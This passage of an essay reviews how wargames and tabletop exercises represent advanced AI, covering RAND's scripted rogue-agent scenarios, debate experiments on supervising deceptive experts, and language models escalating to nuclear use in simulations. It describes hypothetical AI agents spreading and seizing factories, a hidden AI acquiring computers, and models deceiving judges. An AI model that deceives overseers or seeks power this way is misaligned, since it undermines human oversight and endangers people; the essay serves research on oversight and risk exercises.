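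*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted games by how much freedom they give the players and, separately, the facilitator. Chess gives neither any freedom beyond its rules. In Free Kriegsspiel, a military game, players may only move army pieces on a board, but the umpire decides freely what happens to them. Tabletop exercises give both freedom, and Matlin and colleagues note that players can even negotiate with the facilitator over what a move achieves. A persuasive AI player may therefore win by convincing the facilitator, who doesn't represent anyone in the story.

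A designer can find out how much a result depends on the facilitator's rulings by replaying the end of the game with different rulings. In the Washington exercise, the facilitator could have ruled that the hidden AI fails in its first attempt to get more computers, or that the players had kept some loyal AI systems running. If the humans still lose when the facilitator decides every doubtful point in their favour, the result no longer depends on believing that the AI is clever. If they lose only when the facilitator favours the AI, the players have at least learned that the result depends on that belief.

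### Scripting the AI

RAND sets the AI's actions before the participants arrive. Researchers ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The scenario takes two hours and requires no preparation from its 10 to 16 participants.

An expert first briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack that has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee discusses what the President should do. In the second briefing, set a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The committee gives its advice again, and the game ends.

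A script gives every group almost the same crisis, so differences between groups are more likely to come from the participants. One run had three current or former senior officials and eight government staff, while another had a single staff member and 11 analysts. A person playing the AI would have treated these two groups differently, perhaps without meaning to. But four runs are too few to compare types of participants, and the researchers changed the scenario slightly over the course of the study.

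The most useful finding depends little on how realistic the scripted AI is, because officials would have to choose a response before they knew that an AI was involved. Participants in every run saw that the right response depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, so the participants wanted a much faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

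RAND has since compiled observations from 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control. Its report lists the issues participants raised and the capabilities and plans they wanted. The games had no AI player for participants to beat, so they were not trials of humanity against an AI.

The games can't show how an AI would adapt. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted to strike back at the agents, with ideas ranging from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. An actual AI might have copied itself elsewhere before the groups could act. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone networks, so the committee could not count on them to coordinate its response. An AI player would make this sort of countermove, but nobody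 was playing the AI, so the participants had to think of it themselves.

The participants also wanted a psychological analysis of the AI's intentions so that they could communicate with it. A human player would have given them someone to talk to, but would have had to make up the AI's psychology. Leaving the AI silent, as the script does, is more honest, but officials then can't practise negotiating.

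Designers can make a script respond to the players' decisions by writing several versions of each turn. If the committee has four options per turn and each leads to a different situation, the second turn needs four briefings, the third needs 16 and the fifth needs 256. A longer script therefore has to ignore most of what the players decide or have different choices lead to the same events.

Scriptwriters have weeks to think and can consult specialists, while an AI player has half an hour. The writers can check, for instance, whether an attack on a water system is technically possible. But a script can contain only moves that at least one of its human writers thought of.

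### Experts in place of AIs

Rulings and scripts describe a gap in ability that doesn't exist between the players. An experiment can create a real gap by having experts stand in for the AI and novices stand in for everyone else, so that each side is less capable than the one it represents.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued for using such experiments to study debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might recommend Bali, and the other might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The first might then reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know any of this beforehand. Proponents hope that honesty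 wins because a lie should be harder to defend than to refute.

Whether debate works depends partly on human judges, but the machine learning (ML) of 2019 was too limited to hold realistic debates for them to judge. The paper therefore proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. It compared this to a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine, except that here everyone would know. When OpenAI announced the paper, it stated the key assumption that lessons from human debaters "can be transferred to ML".

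*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes such an experiment at New York University. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. In a debate, two people who could read the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, using short quotations as evidence. In a consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge decided when to stop. On average, the judges of human debates saw only 3.5% of the story.

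The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the expert, but the judges were always human. The table shows the share of the 413 sessions in which the judge chose the right answer.

| Who played the experts | Two experts debating | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate helped when people played the experts. A dishonest person arguing alone deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by leaving out evidence that an opponent would have mentioned. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training to be honest and helpful may be partly responsible.

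The human stand-ins therefore revealed a danger that the AI of the time could not. Consulting one expert was less safe than hearing two when the experts were more skilled than GPT-4, but anyone who had tested only GPT-4 would have concluded that both methods were about equally safe. AI systems have become far more skilled since then.

### From a gap between people to a gap above them

Judges were six percentage points more accurate in debates with skilled people than in debates with GPT-4, and six points less accurate in consultancies. The researchers found no significant difference between the results with GPT-4 and those with people, so these trends are an uncertain basis for concluding that debate will work even better with a superintelligence. The improvement in debate also can't continue at the same rate for long. Two more increases of six points would bring accuracy to 96%, above the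 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimate as the best possible score, given that some of the questions are ambiguous.

The kind of gap matters as well as its size. In this experiment, the same 19 people, most of them student debaters, served as both experts and judges, so the experts were no cleverer than the judges. An expert differed from a judge only in having access to the story. With enough time, an expert could have explained everything to the judge, but a superintelligence might rely on reasoning that no judge could follow, however long it spent explaining.

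*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that makes a good judge better and a biased judge worse, so debate might work for judges above some level of ability and fail for those below it. The paper presents this only as an intuition. If it is right, a study with intelligent judges could give excellent results without showing how close those judges were to the level at which debate stops helping.

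The debaters' own limits are also a problem. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest debater might have a winning strategy that none of the students thought of. Vingean uncertainty about a superior mind's moves therefore applies to the experts in an experiment as much as to the AI player in a tabletop exercise.

Their judges also had almost no opinion about the stories beforehand, while officials usually come to a question with opinions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether judges could get to the truth despite what they already believed, in five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges. The debates concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the human judges but not the weaker models, which is encouraging for the use of human judges and a reason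 not to replace them with weak models to save money.

Researchers could test the transfer assumption by studying skill gaps of several sizes. Chess would suit this because players have ratings. Beginners could take advice from club players, then from masters, then from a chess program, with some of the advisers trying to mislead them. If the beginners' results changed steadily as the advisers got stronger, researchers would have some basis for predicting the effect of still stronger advisers. A sudden collapse in the results would be even more useful to know about. Chess also allows the series to continue past the best human, which isn't yet possible for skill at running a country.

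In a tabletop exercise, a designer could ask a retired diplomat to play the AI and students to play the governments. The students would face moves they hadn't thought of, from someone who really is more skilled than they are. No ruling or script can give them that experience. The exercise would show how people behave when they are outmatched, including whether they notice. A win for the diplomat would not set a lower bound on what an AI could do to real governments, because students resist less well than officials.

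Such a game gives stronger evidence when a safeguard fails than when it works. If a week's waiting period doesn't protect students from a diplomat, it is unlikely to protect officials from an AI that outmatches them by more. If it does protect the students, it still hasn't been tested against that larger advantage. Debate may be an exception, since it might work better with more skilled debaters.

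The original reason for using people has also weakened. In 2023, student debaters were a better model of a persuasive future AI than GPT-4 was. By 2026, the AI systems that Hackenburg's group tested were more persuasive than world champion debaters in typed conversations. For skills like persuasion, researchers can now use an AI system instead of a human expert.

### Language models in the AI's seat

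A language model can play faster than people, draw on a vast stock of facts, and repeat the same game hundreds of times. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which models can act as players, facilitator, or both. It ran a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. People can take over any of the roles. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CIA and In-Q-Tel, the investment firm behind the program, have designed games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters.

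In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and had film staged to make the boarding look like aggression. The NATO players split over whether to keep pushing or hold back to avoid a defeat in public opinion. Some said the model's fast replies kept them under constant pressure.

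Four experts on Russia reviewed the game afterwards, and the NATO players gave their own assessments. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and military pressure. But the model was more logical and measured than the Kremlin, and its plans always ran smoothly, without the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper the real Russian state. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and claiming a safety zone under a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one.

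This sort of review is possible because Russia exists and has a long record. Nobody could check a model's portrayal of a superintelligence in the same way.

### How much the brief decides

Language models have a reputation for starting nuclear wars in wargames. The Decoder quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University as saying of her team's wargames, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," a reference to the Cold War general famous for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. Her team suspects that models escalate because the literature they learn from is mostly about conflict.

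*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such behaviour. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases random accidents built into the game escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level.

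League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but didn't find it at first. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The countries found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after the designers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. Then the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and restraint and peace broke down. The table compares these games with the others.

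| Game | Instructions or setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hogan and Brennen | Both leaders want to avoid war at all costs | Armed conflict in 1 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen | One leader wants that, the other will accept war | Armed conflict in 4 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen | Both leaders will accept war for national goals | Armed conflict in 14 of 20 runs |
| League and Dawson | Players set their own aims | No war |
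| League and Dawson | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear weapons used |
| Payne, GPT-5.2 only | No deadline | Tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne, GPT-5.2 only | Deadline | Tactical nuclear weapons in every game |
| Wolfe | Penalty for escalation | Steady pressure without open war or nuclear threats |

Chance could easily explain the difference between one and four conflicts in 20 runs, but it is a much less likely explanation for 14. The games suggest that a model's aggression depends heavily on what the designer asks for. Wolfe says one likely reason the model playing Russia was cautious is that escalation carried a penalty. A designer learns very little from seeing a model seek power after telling it to play a power-seeking AI.

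A model's disposition seems to affect how much it escalates, although League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from a game's objectives instead. In Payne's games without a deadline, Claude won every game against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost every one, because Claude kept escalating and GPT-5.2 held back. The models had the same rules and the same kind of role, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. An earlier comparison that Payne cites also found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same crisis.

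The results don't settle the question, as League and Dawson say. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could propose any move, while Payne's had to choose from a list. Payne's deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the crises were extreme, often with a government facing annihilation, and that Payne didn't use the companies' strongest models. Researchers could separate two of these causes by running one crisis in four versions, with and without a set objective, and with and without a list of moves. This would cost far less with language models than with generals.

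### A model playing its own successor

A model playing Russia can draw on a century of writing about what Russia did, but a model playing a superintelligence can draw on little except fiction, forecasts and arguments. If Schneider's team is right that models fight the way books about war describe, a model playing a future AI may well behave like the AIs in books, with a secret plan and a wish to rule. It may even have learned from the scenario *AI 2027*. If an exercise used such a model to explore that forecast, the model could repeat the forecast's own ideas, and the organizers could mistake them for confirmation.

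A designer can test for this by writing two briefs that give the character the same goals, abilities and position. One tells the model that it is playing a superintelligent AI, and the other calls the character a secretive research institute. If the model plots as the AI but bargains as the institute, the word "AI" is influencing how it plays the character.

Models are prone to mirror-imaging too. In one of Payne's games, Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, attributed it to poor self-control. If a model misreads a contemporary in this way, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a far more capable system.

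A current model also cannot think of plans that only a far more capable system could find. Repeating the game helps find plans that are rare but within the model's reach. It might take thousands of games to see a move as unlikely as AlphaGo's move 37. Playing that many is feasible with software but not with people, though someone would still have to pick the move out of the transcripts.

For a scenario set in the near future, a language model has an advantage over any human player as a stand-in, because it is an AI system with an AI's uneven abilities, and it has no face or friendships to help it persuade people. If today's model talks the players into handing over a data centre, that is much stronger evidence that next year's model could do so than the same result from a charming human. The other two premises of the lower-bound argument would still have to hold.

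That advantage shrinks as the scenario progresses. A current model may be fairly close to the character it plays in the first turn of the AI 2027 exercise, but by the last turn the character is a superintelligence, and the model is in much the same position as Adler with his dice.
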